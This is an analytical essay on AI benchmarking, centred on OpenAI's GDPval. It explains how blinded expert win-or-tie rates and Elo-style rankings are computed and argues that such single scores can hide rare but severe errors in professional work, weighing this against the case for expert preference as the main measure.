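# What Expert Preference Win Rates Show and Hide About Severe AI Failures

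## How blinded expert comparisons produce a claim of parity

A blinded expert comparison measures an AI model's work against a professional's. A grader from the relevant occupation receives two finished pieces of work for the same task, without being told who or what made them, and says which is better or that they tie. After many such comparisons, the developer publishes the percentage that the model won, or the percentage that it won or tied. Once that percentage reaches about 50% against experienced professionals, developers describe the model as being at parity with them.

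Blinded expert comparisons suit work that has no single correct answer, such as a slide deck or care plan. A program can't mark this work against an answer key, so experts in the field judge it instead. The drawback is that a single percentage summarizes everything the graders noticed, from a clumsy chart to an error that would injure a patient. How much that percentage reveals about dangerous errors depends partly on how it is produced. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, first released in September 2025, is a good example of the full process.

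### From one request to nine verdicts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, accountants, film editors and concierges. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and selected the mainly digital occupations in each that earn the most in total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if OpenAI's GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. Professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through at least three human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the paper's scores come from this public subset.

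Each task consists of a request and a deliverable, which is the finished work the professional produced in response. Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster (2026) gives one request in full. In it, the model has the role of a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club's secondary membership lets incoming members live on the property while they buy or build a house, and the concierge team needs a written procedure for booking these stays. The procedure must be a PDF with every step, screenshots, professional branding and a layout that works on paper and on screen. Two Word files supply the steps and the screenshots. The model gets this material once, with no way to get clarification about the club's branding or feedback on a draft. This is a modest job for a set in which tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and a few take weeks.

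OpenAI's team ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks and gave each result to three different expert graders. The graders saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables, and wrote down their reasons. This produced nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took more than 1,980 hours of professional time.

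Those 1,980 verdicts provide less information than 1,980 independent comparisons would. Each model output received three verdicts, and all nine verdicts for a task compare the model's work with the same human deliverable. If that deliverable is unusually weak, the model can win all nine. The precision of the final percentage therefore depends mostly on the number of tasks, which is 220.

The choice of tasks also limits what parity can mean. GDPval excludes physical work and work that depends on talking to colleagues, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. Graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified, a higher share than most people see at work. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the context.

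### What counts as parity

The model wins a comparison if the grader ranks its deliverable higher, ties if the grader finds the two deliverables equally good, and loses otherwise. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins, and the win-or-tie rate is the share it wins or ties. A third measure counts each tie as half a win.

Suppose a model wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 10 and loses 50. Its win rate is 40%, its win-or-tie rate is 50%, and its win rate counting each tie as half a win is 45%. Someone writing a press release could use these results to report either that the model trails professionals by a clear margin or that it has caught up with them. The professionals won or tied 60 of the 100 comparisons. If there are any ties, a win-or-tie rate of 50% means that the professionals won more often than the model did. The two sides win equally often when the win-or-tie rate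 is 50% plus half the share of ties, which is 55% in this example.

OpenAI counts ties in the model's favor. The 2026 poster sets its parity line at 50% and compares wins plus ties with it. The original paper, though, uses more than one measure. Its appendix defines the win rate as how often graders rate the model's deliverable better than the human's, and lists 39.0% for GPT-5. The main text gives 47.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, but that figure includes ties. If the appendix's definition is read literally, the two figures do not belong in one ranking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, takes its GDPval data from the public leaderboard and plots the win rate by default, with wins plus ties as a menu option. Its chart can therefore show a lower number than an OpenAI announcement for the same model and the same verdicts.

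### How blind the graders were

Blinding is meant to keep a grader's opinion of AI, or of a particular company, from affecting the verdict. GDPval's blinding was only partial, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. They removed model names from the file names but left style and content alone, so stylistic clues remained. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced also contained stray black squares. The paper treats these as a formatting problem, but a grader who had seen them twice would be unlikely to attribute a third such PDF to a human.

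If graders can recognize AI work, the effect on the score is hard to predict. A grader who distrusts machines may mark down work that looks machine-made, while one who expects good work from a particular model may rate its work higher. Researchers could roughly estimate the size of the effect by asking graders to guess who made each deliverable, then comparing the verdicts of those who guessed right and those who guessed wrong. Until someone does that, "blinded" is best taken to mean only that the work carried no label.

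### How far the graders agree

Even without any clue about authorship, two experts can look at the same pair of documents and prefer different ones. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues code a vote as 1 when the grader prefers the model's work, 0 when the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two votes H1 and H2 on the same model output, agreement is

1 − |H1 − H2|

which comes to 1 for identical votes, 0 when one grader calls a win and the other a loss, and 0.5 when only one of them calls a tie. They average this over the pairs of graders for each output and then over the outputs. Experts agreed with one another at 70.8%. An automated grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5 to imitate the experts, agreed with them at 65.7%.

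These agreement figures look better than they are because graders voting at random would also agree about half the time. If two graders voted at random, with 40% wins, 10% ties and 50% losses, they would cast the same vote with probability 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.42. Exactly one of them would call a tie with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and each such case counts as half an agreement, which adds 0.09. Their expected agreement is therefore 51%. The experts' agreement is about 40% of the way from 51% to 100%, and the automated grader's is about 30%.

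Chance agreement between graders is higher for weak models. GPT-4o's win rate in the appendix is 12.5%, and two graders who voted for it at random that often, and against it otherwise, would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models. They attribute this to how easily graders can tell those models' output from human work, but higher chance agreement also explains some of it. Since the 70.8% agreement rate pools strong and weak models, the corresponding chance agreement is probably a little above 51%. They do not use chance-corrected statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which they consider less applicable to votes on an ordered scale, although weighted versions of kappa exist for such votes.

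The percentage is still meaningful. Over many comparisons, random disagreement between graders mostly averages out, although a preference that most graders share does not. Random errors also pull win rates towards 50%, raising those below it and lowering those above it. If a model does the better work in 30% of cases and graders get one verdict in five backwards, the model scores 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%.

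The automated grader has no internet access, runs only Python code, and cannot reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. It also agrees less with experts when grading OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models favour their own output. They still recommend human graders. It therefore matters who or what graded any GDPval score, and this is less clear for the later scores than for the early ones.

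### From 47.6% to 84.9%, and then silence

In the first results, from September 2025, human experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases, the best of seven models. (The paper's next sentence speaks of models matching or beating experts in "just over half the tasks", which fits 47.6% only if the count runs over something other than that model's deliverables.)

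Patwardhan and colleagues then presented the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. On the poster, they reported wins and ties of roughly 74% for a top model, with several models above 50%, and wrote that frontier models "now match or exceed expert-level deliverable quality". In the proceedings, they kept the older wording that the best models are "approaching" experts. Human graders most likely produced the 74% figure too, since the poster describes the same blinded expert comparisons as the paper and presents the figure as a result against industry experts.

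OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% for the new model, 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither the table nor the passage on knowledge work identifies the graders. The 84.9% may come from human experts, but this is less certain than it is for the 47.6%. Small gaps in the table also call for caution. GPT-5.5 Pro, the version that OpenAI offers for harder questions, scored 82.3%, below the standard model. If OpenAI used the 220 public tasks, chance in which tasks were included could shift a rate near 85% by a couple of points, enough to reorder the top of the list.

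That was the last win-or-tie rate in OpenAI's launch tables through September. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, instead reports GDPval-AA, an outside company's rating. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include neither, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also pointed out. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) cites a different test as evidence on professional work, Agents' Last Exam, which covers multistep professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

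One plausible reason for the change is that a rate of 85% leaves little room to show progress. Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated this, and listed the win rate's lack of an upper limit as one of GDPval's strengths, because stronger models could replace the human baseline once models had overtaken it. The percentage would then no longer measure parity with professionals.

### GDPval-AA, a ranking with AI judges

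Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives OpenAI's public tasks to many models and compares the models with one another. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model works with a command line and web access. One of three AI models, rather than a human expert, then ranks two submissions for the same task without knowing which model made which.

A statistical fit turns the rankings into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. An Elo rating is a kind of Bradley–Terry score, which estimates each system's strength from many pairwise results and gives the chance that one system beats another. Under the standard Elo formula, a system with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss.

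Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA can't be compared, because both the judges and the scale's reference point have changed. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge in the first version, and GPT-5.2 led with 1,428. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the panel of three judges dates from June 2026, as does a new scale that puts the human experts' own deliverables at about 1,000. The current version, v2.1, instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600.

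The June scale allows a rough comparison with OpenAI's percentages. GPT-5.5 scores 1,493.7 in OpenAI's July table, which is 494 points above the professionals if systems-analysis.ru has the human level right. By the standard formula, AI judges would then prefer GPT-5.5's work to the professionals' about 94 times in 100. OpenAI's April figure for the same model was 84.9%, including ties. The models had different tools and working conditions in the two measurements, so the difference in judges may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still too wide to plot the two measures as a single series.

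In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. The margins are about 25 points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain. No OpenAI model is in the top fifteen. Artificial Analysis has excluded GDPval-AA from its main Intelligence Index since version 5.0 but still maintains the ranking separately.

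| Date | System | Score | Opponent | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% wins or ties | Professionals | Human experts |
| ICLR 2026 | Top model | About 74% wins or ties | Professionals | Human experts, by the poster's account of the method |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% wins or ties | Professionals | Not named in the results table |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,747.8 Elo (GDPval-AA v2) | Other models, with professionals at about 1,000 | Panel of AI judges |
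| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 Elo (GDPval-AA v2.1) | Other models | Panel of AI judges |

Whoever does the grading, each system receives a single score. Two models could each win or tie 85 of 100 comparisons but have very different worst cases. One might lose the other 15 because its memos are thin and its charts are ugly, while the second might lose them because it invented a figure in an audit, gave a nurse the wrong dose, or left a liability clause out of a contract. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate how badly GPT-5's losing work failed, but those ratings do not affect the win-or-tie rate. What developers should publish so that readers can tell two such models apart remains an open question.

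## What the arithmetic of a win rate discards

A win rate can't separate two such models, because each comparison records which piece of work was better but not how much better it was. For a random task, let X be the worth of the model's deliverable and Y the worth of the professional's. The win rate estimates P(X > Y), the probability that the model's deliverable is worth more. Counting each tie as half a win gives P(X > Y) + ½P(X = Y), which *Longitudinal Extension of the Win Odds for Ordinal Repeated Measurements*, a paper on medical statistics, calls the probabilistic index. It suits outcomes that people can rank but not measure. Both quantities depend only on the order of X and Y, so neither would change if a deliverable that already lost became a thousand times worse.

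Defenders and critics of the win rate can both accept this. They disagree about how much the missing distances matter in practice.

### Same win rate, different worth

Suppose the human's work is always worth 70 on some scale. Systems A and B each produce work worth 75 on 85% of tasks, and differ only in how far their work falls below 70 on the other 15%.

| | Worth 75 | Worth 65 | Worth −1,000 | Win rate | Mean worth |
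|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 85% | 15% | 0% | 85% | 73.5 |
| System B | 85% | 12% | 3% | 85% | 41.55 |

The means are 0.85 × 75 + 0.15 × 65 = 73.5 for A and 0.85 × 75 + 0.12 × 65 + 0.03 × (−1,000) = 41.55 for B. A client who replaces the human with A gains 3.5 per task on average, while one who chooses B loses 28.45. The figure of −1,000 is arbitrary, but B's average falls below the human's as long as its disasters are worth less than about −52.

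If there are no ties, the model's average advantage over the human is

w × G − (1 − w) × L

where w is the win rate, G is the average margin when the model wins and L is the average margin when it loses. The win rate supplies only w. At 85%, the model is worse than the human on average if L is more than about 5.7 times G. For system A, both margins are 5. For system B, G is 5 and L is 218.

A system can also win most comparisons and still have the lower mean. Suppose system C produces work worth 76 on 97% of tasks and −1,000 on the other 3%. It beats A on 97% of tasks, but its mean is 43.72. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a smaller example with three prompts. One model corrects a critical medical error, which is worth 100, and the other gives slightly better answers to the remaining two prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three prompts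 but is far worse overall.

The same simplification can affect estimates of how much money a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the cost of a workflow in which an expert reviews the model's deliverable, for $86 on average, and redoes the task, for $361, if it isn't good enough. They set the probability of redoing the task at one minus the win rate. With GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%, the expected cost is about 86 + 0.61 × 361 = $306, so the professional working alone costs 1.18 times as much. Every loss adds $361 in this calculation, whether the deliverable lacked detail or recommended fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately high in some fields.

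### Three layers of averaging

A published win rate averages over graders, over runs of the model and over tasks, and a severe failure can fade at each step.

If an AI deliverable has a fatal flaw that each grader independently notices with probability 0.4, and graders who miss it prefer the deliverable for its other qualities, the flawed work wins 60% of its comparisons. Adding graders makes that 60% more precise but doesn't lower it. With a majority vote of three graders, the flawed work wins more often, about 65% of the time, even though there is a 78% chance that at least one of them saw the flaw. A rule that sent every reported fatal flaw to a second reviewer would use that grader's report, but in a win rate it counts only as one vote for the human's work.

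A win rate also hides inconsistency between a model's runs on the same task. Suppose two of GDPval's three runs on a task are excellent and one is disastrous. If all the graders notice the disastrous one, the model wins six of its nine comparisons, or 67%. It would get the same 67% if the third run were only slightly weaker than the human's work. If graders miss the disastrous flaw at the rate above, the expected score rises to 87%, but a client who asks for the work once still has a one-in-three chance of receiving the disastrous version.

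Averaging over tasks can hide poor performance in an entire occupation. Each of GDPval's 44 occupations contributes about 2.3% of the public subset's score, so a model that wins 87% of comparisons in 43 occupations and none in the last, say nursing, still wins 85% overall. Tasks also count equally, although their estimated values range from $12.59 to $4,114.20. Weighting tasks by value wouldn't solve the problem, because the estimates reflect hours and wages rather than the harm a mistake could do.

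Patwardhan and colleagues publish win rates by sector and occupation, and some occupations have low rates for every model. These breakdowns help readers find weak fields. But with five public tasks per occupation, the estimates are rough, and a low rate doesn't show whether the losing work was dangerous or just inferior. Even an occupation can be too broad a category, since failures in medicine may concentrate in particular specialties.

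Pooling votes across languages can hide large differences in how models rank. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. Arena is a public site where users choose between two models' answers. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages. Part of that drop may be chance, because rankings for small language groups rest on few votes. But rankings within language groups predicted votes much better than the global ranking did, which would be surprising if the differences between groups were only noise.

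### What a Bradley–Terry score adds

The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores can look like the missing distance. The model behind them gives each system i a score θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed results most probable. The calculation uses only the counts of how often each system beat each other system. Systems A and B both beat the human in 85% of comparisons, so both score ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 above the human, or about 301 Elo points. Changing the value of B's disasters from −1,000 to −1,000,000 would not change its score.

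The rating gap between two systems measures how often one beats the other. In November's GDPval-AA ranking from Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. By the standard formula, judges should prefer Opus 5.5's work about 55% of the time. The gap doesn't measure how bad its work is in the other 45%.

Graders presumably agree more often about large differences than about small ones, so the share of votes should carry some information about how far apart two answers are in quality. Whitfill and Slocum object that agreement also depends on how easy a difference is to see. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Both pairs produce a vote share near 100%, so the model scores the two improvements as equally large.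 When most graders miss a subtle but fatal flaw, the model scores a large difference as a small one.

Adding weaker opponents recovers a little of the discarded information. Against an opponent whose work is always worth 60, system A wins every comparison and system B wins 97%, so B's disasters show up as losses. But work worth 55 and work worth −1,000 both lose to this opponent, so they lower the win rate equally. A's perfect record also gives it no finite Bradley–Terry score. For this reason, *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, treats only the ranking as meaningful in such cases.

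Other summaries of the same results have the same limit. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, shows that average win rate, average rank and Bradley–Terry scores put models in the same order. For its AA-Briefcase test, Artificial Analysis fits Crowd-BT, a variant of Bradley–Terry that also accounts for the quality of each judge. This can reduce the influence of unreliable judges, but it doesn't distinguish a narrow loss from a disaster.

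Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can reliably identify the model a person prefers overall from votes alone. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two people agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but disagree about which prompt matters more, and so prefer different models overall. Because their votes are identical, any method that uses only the votes must choose the same model for both people and will be wrong for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum were writing about training models on human preferences, but choosing a model from a leaderboard poses the same problem.

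### When a win rate is enough

Discarding the distances does no harm when wins and losses are of similar size. If G and L are equal, the model's average advantage is G × (2w − 1), which rises with the win rate and is positive above 50%. This is true of System A and of any job where the worst plausible deliverable is a dull one that somebody has to rewrite.

A win rate can also point the right way when one side's work stochastically dominates the other's. By the standard definition, which Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) use in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, X dominates Y to the first order if

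P(X ≤ t) ≤ P(Y ≤ t) for every threshold t

If X first-order dominates Y, X is never more likely than Y to fall to or below any given level. That includes whatever level counts as a severe error, so a model that dominates the professional makes severe errors no more often than the professional does. Its mean is also at least as high. Second-order dominance is a weaker condition. It requires the average of the worst 1%, the worst 5% and every other worst fraction, known as the expected shortfall, to be at least as high for X as for Y. When this holds, anyone who prefers better outcomes and dislikes risk would choose X.

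If a model has first-order dominance over the professional, and graders compare deliverables drawn independently from each, the model will win at least half the time, counting ties as half a win. But GDPval compares work on the same task, so a dominant model can win less than half the time. Suppose the model's work on three tasks is worth 60, 70 and 80, and the professional's is worth 65, 75 and 50. Sorted from worst to best, the model's results are better at every position, so it dominates. Yet the professional wins two of the three tasks. If graders compared every model deliverable with every human one, the model would win six of nine comparisons. *Who's Winning?* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, discusses this kind of discrepancy as Hand's paradox.

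A win rate also can't establish that one system dominates another. Systems A and B both win 85% against the human, yet A dominates B because it does at least as well at every threshold. Checking for dominance requires a score for each deliverable, and anyone who has those scores doesn't need to rely on the win rate. Nitsure and colleagues had such scores from eight automatic metrics for a group of older models. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last in the rankings based on dominance. Nitsure and colleagues warn that ranking models by mean win rate is risky because it ignores how the models fail.

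### Would "much worse" votes repair the problem?

One remedy is to ask graders how much better one piece of work is than the other. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of chatbot answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators had to favor one answer.

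Such a scale does distinguish the two systems. If work slightly better than the human's counts as 1, slightly worse as −1 and much worse as −3, system A averages 0.70 and system B 0.64. The order is right, but B still appears comfortably better than the human. The scale stops at "much worse", so a disaster weighs only three times as much as a small loss, when in the example it is 214 times as large. To bring B's average to zero, "much worse" would have to count for about −24. Publishing the share of "much worse" votes would be more informative than averaging them, because readers would see B's 3%, provided that graders noticed the disasters.

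Annotators also disagree about how much better one answer is than the other. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.489. They raised it to 0.843 by keeping the three most similar votes on each pair and dropping pairs where those votes still differed widely. This is a reasonable way to clean training data, but it could remove the votes that reveal severe errors. If three annotators find a flawed answer slightly better and a fourth spots the flaw and calls it much worse, the procedure discards the fourth vote. If only two annotators oppose the one who spotted the flaw, it discards the whole pair.

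Most evidence on whether the extra detail is useful comes from training reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. When Wang and colleagues gave stronger preferences more weight, accuracy on a test of picking the better answer rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports a statistically insignificant gain of 0.6 points from labels of "slight" and "clear" preference. Strength labels seem to carry some information, but neither result shows that they identify severe errors.

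Measuring preferences in money avoids the cap on the scale. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, which took about 6–10% longer than a plain vote. In one experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. A method that used the payments matched that preference in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for a method that used plain votes. This is good evidence that measuring the strength of preferences helps with ordinary chatbot answers. However, the payments were hypothetical, and a grader who overlooks a wrong dose will still offer to pay for the answer with the better layout.

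Graded votes and payments still compare one answer with another. If the model's contract and the professional's both omit the same liability clause, a grader can correctly rate them as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both answers as invalid, and Arena lets users vote that both are bad, but both research teams excluded those votes from their analyses.

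## The case for expert preference as the main measure

Someone can accept all these limits and still want the win rate as the main measure. Clients judge professional work as a whole, and an expert in the field can do the same on their behalf. Every alternative requires someone to decide in advance what matters and how much.

### Qualities that no answer key captures

Patwardhan and colleagues list subjectivity among GDPval's strengths. Besides correctness, their graders often weigh structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance. They judge which deliverable "better fulfilled the task request", a question broad enough that a lawyer comparing two memos can reward the one that opens with the client's real problem, even if nobody listed that as a requirement.

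According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced GDPval, the task writers also wrote detailed scoring rubrics. The automated grader receives a rubric with each pair of deliverables, but the headline figure comes from the experts' preferences. One argument for using preferences is that a rubric covers only what its writer foresaw. If a model invents a court case, the rubric may not cover it, but an expert who notices can still vote against the work.

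Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' written reasons into types of failure. For GPT-5, graders objected to missing content in 5.40% of all samples, broken formatting in 5.05% and factual errors in 2.22%. A program that only checked facts would have missed most of these complaints. The low figure for factual errors doesn't prove that such errors were rare, since the figures include only what graders noticed and wrote down. The categories also reflect the kind of fault rather than its harm, so "missing content" could mean an absent summary or an absent allergy warning.

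### A baseline that testers can replace

Another reason to keep the win rate as the main measure is that it has no upper limit, which Patwardhan and colleagues count among GDPval's strengths. Even if two models each beat professionals 97% of the time, experts could compare them directly and might prefer one in 60% of comparisons.

Votes are also easier to combine across occupations than scores. A nurse's 7 out of 10 and a film editor's 7 out of 10 may reflect different standards, but both graders can say which of two deliverables is better. One number can therefore summarize votes from 44 occupations without a common scoring scale.

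Comparing a model with a stronger opponent helps track progress, but a win doesn't show that the model's work is safe to use. Comparisons don't reveal errors that both sides share, and two models with similar training may share more errors than a model and a professional do.

### Comparative judgement and school essays

Another argument for preferences is that people compare two things more reliably than they score one. It goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed the law of comparative judgement in 1927. In Thurstone's model, a judge's impression of a piece of work varies from one look to the next, and the judge prefers whichever piece makes the stronger impression at the time. In the simplest version, impressions of every piece vary independently and by the same amount, σ, which gives

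P(judge prefers A to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (σ√2))

where μA and μB are the average impressions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is one σ above B's, judges prefer A about 76% of the time. Researchers can work backwards from many such percentages to place each piece on a scale. The Bradley–Terry model does the same with a logistic curve. Both scales measure impressions, so a flaw that no judge sees has no effect on them.

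Exam researchers have used this method, known as comparative judgement, since the 1990s, and some have promoted it as a replacement for marking. *Rank ordering versus marking*, a study by Holmes, Black and Morin for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, explains that it removes the effect of differences in examiners' strictness. An examiner who takes five marks off every essay lowers all the scores but would still prefer the same essay in each pair. Studies of comparative judgement typically report reliabilities above 0.8 and often above 0.9, where 1 would mean no measurement error.

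Some of the best recent evidence for expert preference comes from Walland and Benton (2026), *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. Examiners compared 150 English essays from national exams for 16-year-olds, with about 19 comparisons per essay. The resulting scores correlated at 0.74 with the same students' marks on a similar essay, compared with 0.64 for ordinary marking by one examiner.

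Walland and Benton estimate that achieving this improvement would take 568 hours per 1,000 essays, compared with 149 hours for ordinary marking. Using only four comparisons per essay would reduce the time to 122 hours, but reliability fell to 0.38. They also had examiners assign each essay to a broad level instead of giving it an exact mark. Combining three examiners' levels would take 157 hours per 1,000 essays and gave a correlation of 0.71. That trial used different essays, so the small gap between 0.71 and 0.74 means little.

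An earlier experiment by Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, suggests that putting essays side by side adds little in itself. One group of examiners had compared 150 essays in pairs, and another group of 17 had marked them individually. For each real comparison, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that one of the 17 had given the two essays and counted the higher mark as a win. Scores built from these artificial comparisons predicted the students' other English results about as well as scores from the real ones. They conclude that the benefit comes from collecting many opinions and combining them with a statistical model. The real comparisons took about as long as marking every essay three times, but predicted other results only as well as marking them twice. However, the examiners who compared essays favored long ones no more than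 ordinary markers did.

Holmes and colleagues found no advantage for ranking either. Examiners ranked 60 answers to each of three history questions and also marked them in the usual way. Their rankings agreed with the principal examiner's no more closely than their marks did.

High reliability figures also need some caution. In Benton and Gallacher's data, a version that chose pairs adaptively had a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs, yet its scores predicted other results less well. Judges can also agree perfectly while all missing the same mistake, so high reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ofqual researchers note in *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025) that little research has established how accurately comparisons align standards between exams.

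This evidence supports expert comparison as a workable way to measure average quality, but doesn't show that it beats scoring when both methods use several graders. It also gives little reason to trust the result for any single GDPval deliverable, because that result rests on three votes against one opponent. *Comparative Judgement*, by the exam board AQA, counts it as an advantage that no rogue judgement can decide a student's result. For severe errors this can be a drawback, since the only grader to spot a wrong dose also looks like a rogue judge. The statistical models used in comparative judgement can partly remedy this by flagging work on which judges disagree unusually often, so that someone can look at it again.

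### Does a vote already include severity?

The most direct answer to the worry about severe errors is that experts already take them into account. Patwardhan and colleagues don't spell out this argument, but it follows naturally from their decision to let graders weigh everything together:

1. Graders work in the occupation and know which mistakes do harm. They also take their time, spending 109 minutes on average when they first grade a GDPval task.
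2. When a grader finds a dangerous error, it outweighs the deliverable's other merits, so the deliverable loses.
3. The grader decides how much the error matters in context. A wrong digit is worse in a dose than in a page number, and an expert doesn't need a table of penalties to see this.
4. A model that makes dangerous errors more often therefore loses more often, and its win rate falls. A separate severity score would count the same errors again, with weights that somebody had to invent.

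The point about invented weights is serious, because −100 or −100,000 would have been as easy to defend as the −1,000 assigned to a disaster in the earlier example. A comparison also accounts for professionals' mistakes, since the model wins the vote when the human's mistake is worse.

The case for expert preference as the main measure depends on graders noticing dangerous errors, which researchers can test. It also depends on votes reflecting how large an error is, which they can't do in a win rate because it counts every vote equally, however severe the error.

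Suppose graders notice every dangerous error, and a model wins 85% of comparisons when its work contains no such error and loses whenever it does. If 3% of its deliverables contain one, its win rate is 0.97 × 85%, or about 82.5%. The drop is about 2.5 points however harmful the errors are, which is small enough to be mistaken for chance variation in a test of 220 tasks.

Better presentation could hide an even larger problem. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points with a prompt that was mostly about layout and formatting. The prompt removed the black squares from PDFs and cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. If the model in the example rose from 85% to 90% this way, but also began to make a dangerous error in one of every 20 deliverables and lost every comparison on those, its win rate would be 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%, which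 is still higher than before.

The argument therefore holds for individual comparisons but not for the overall win rate, which counts every loss the same. Weighting losses equally is also a choice, and it suits severe errors only if somebody catches the losing work before it does damage.

### From votes to dollars

That assumption becomes more important when researchers use win rates to estimate economic value. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, estimate how much value AI systems produce per unit of energy on GDPval's 220 public tasks. They value each task at G, the hours an expert took multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. If C is the cost of running the AI system, then

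net value = Y × G − C

where Y is 1 if the system's work wins or ties against the expert's and 0 if it loses. A $200 task that costs $2 to run therefore adds $198 after a win or tie and subtracts $2 after a loss.

An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, makes this classification. Its classifications matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 84%. By this method, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 produces an average net value of $72.27 per task.

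This value depends heavily on whose work the model is compared with. When Zeinali and colleagues compared the same GLM 5.2 deliverables with work by experts who had used AI, the model won or tied about half as often, and its net value per unit of energy fell by 70%. Part of that fall occurred because those experts worked faster, which lowered the value of each task. A baseline that can be replaced is useful for tracking progress, but it is a poor basis for pricing a deliverable because the estimated value can change when the deliverable has not.

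Zeinali and colleagues describe counting a loss as worth nothing as conservative about partial credit. This is fair for a thin memo that a colleague could still use, but it is generous for a dangerous deliverable, because it assumes that nobody acts on the work. In the study, the judge can identify losing work by comparing it with a finished expert version. A client who gives the task to a model has no such version, so someone has to review the deliverable. Zeinali and colleagues leave the costs of review and liability to future studies. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that expert review costs $86 per deliverable, which is more than GLM 5.2's net value per task. The comparison is rough because the two averages weight tasks differently, but review is clearly not a minor expense.

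The treatment of flawed wins is harder to defend. If the judge overlooks a wrong dose, or the expert's version contains the same mistake, the model can still be credited with the task's full value. Zeinali and colleagues acknowledge that winning a comparison doesn't establish absolute quality or real savings, and they don't assume the experts' work is free of errors. But their dollar figures can't reflect a loss larger than the cost of running the system. If one task in every 1,000 contained an undetected error that cost a client about $72,000, those losses would cancel all the net value the method credits to GLM 5.2.

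## The case for publishing a severe-failure count beside the win rate

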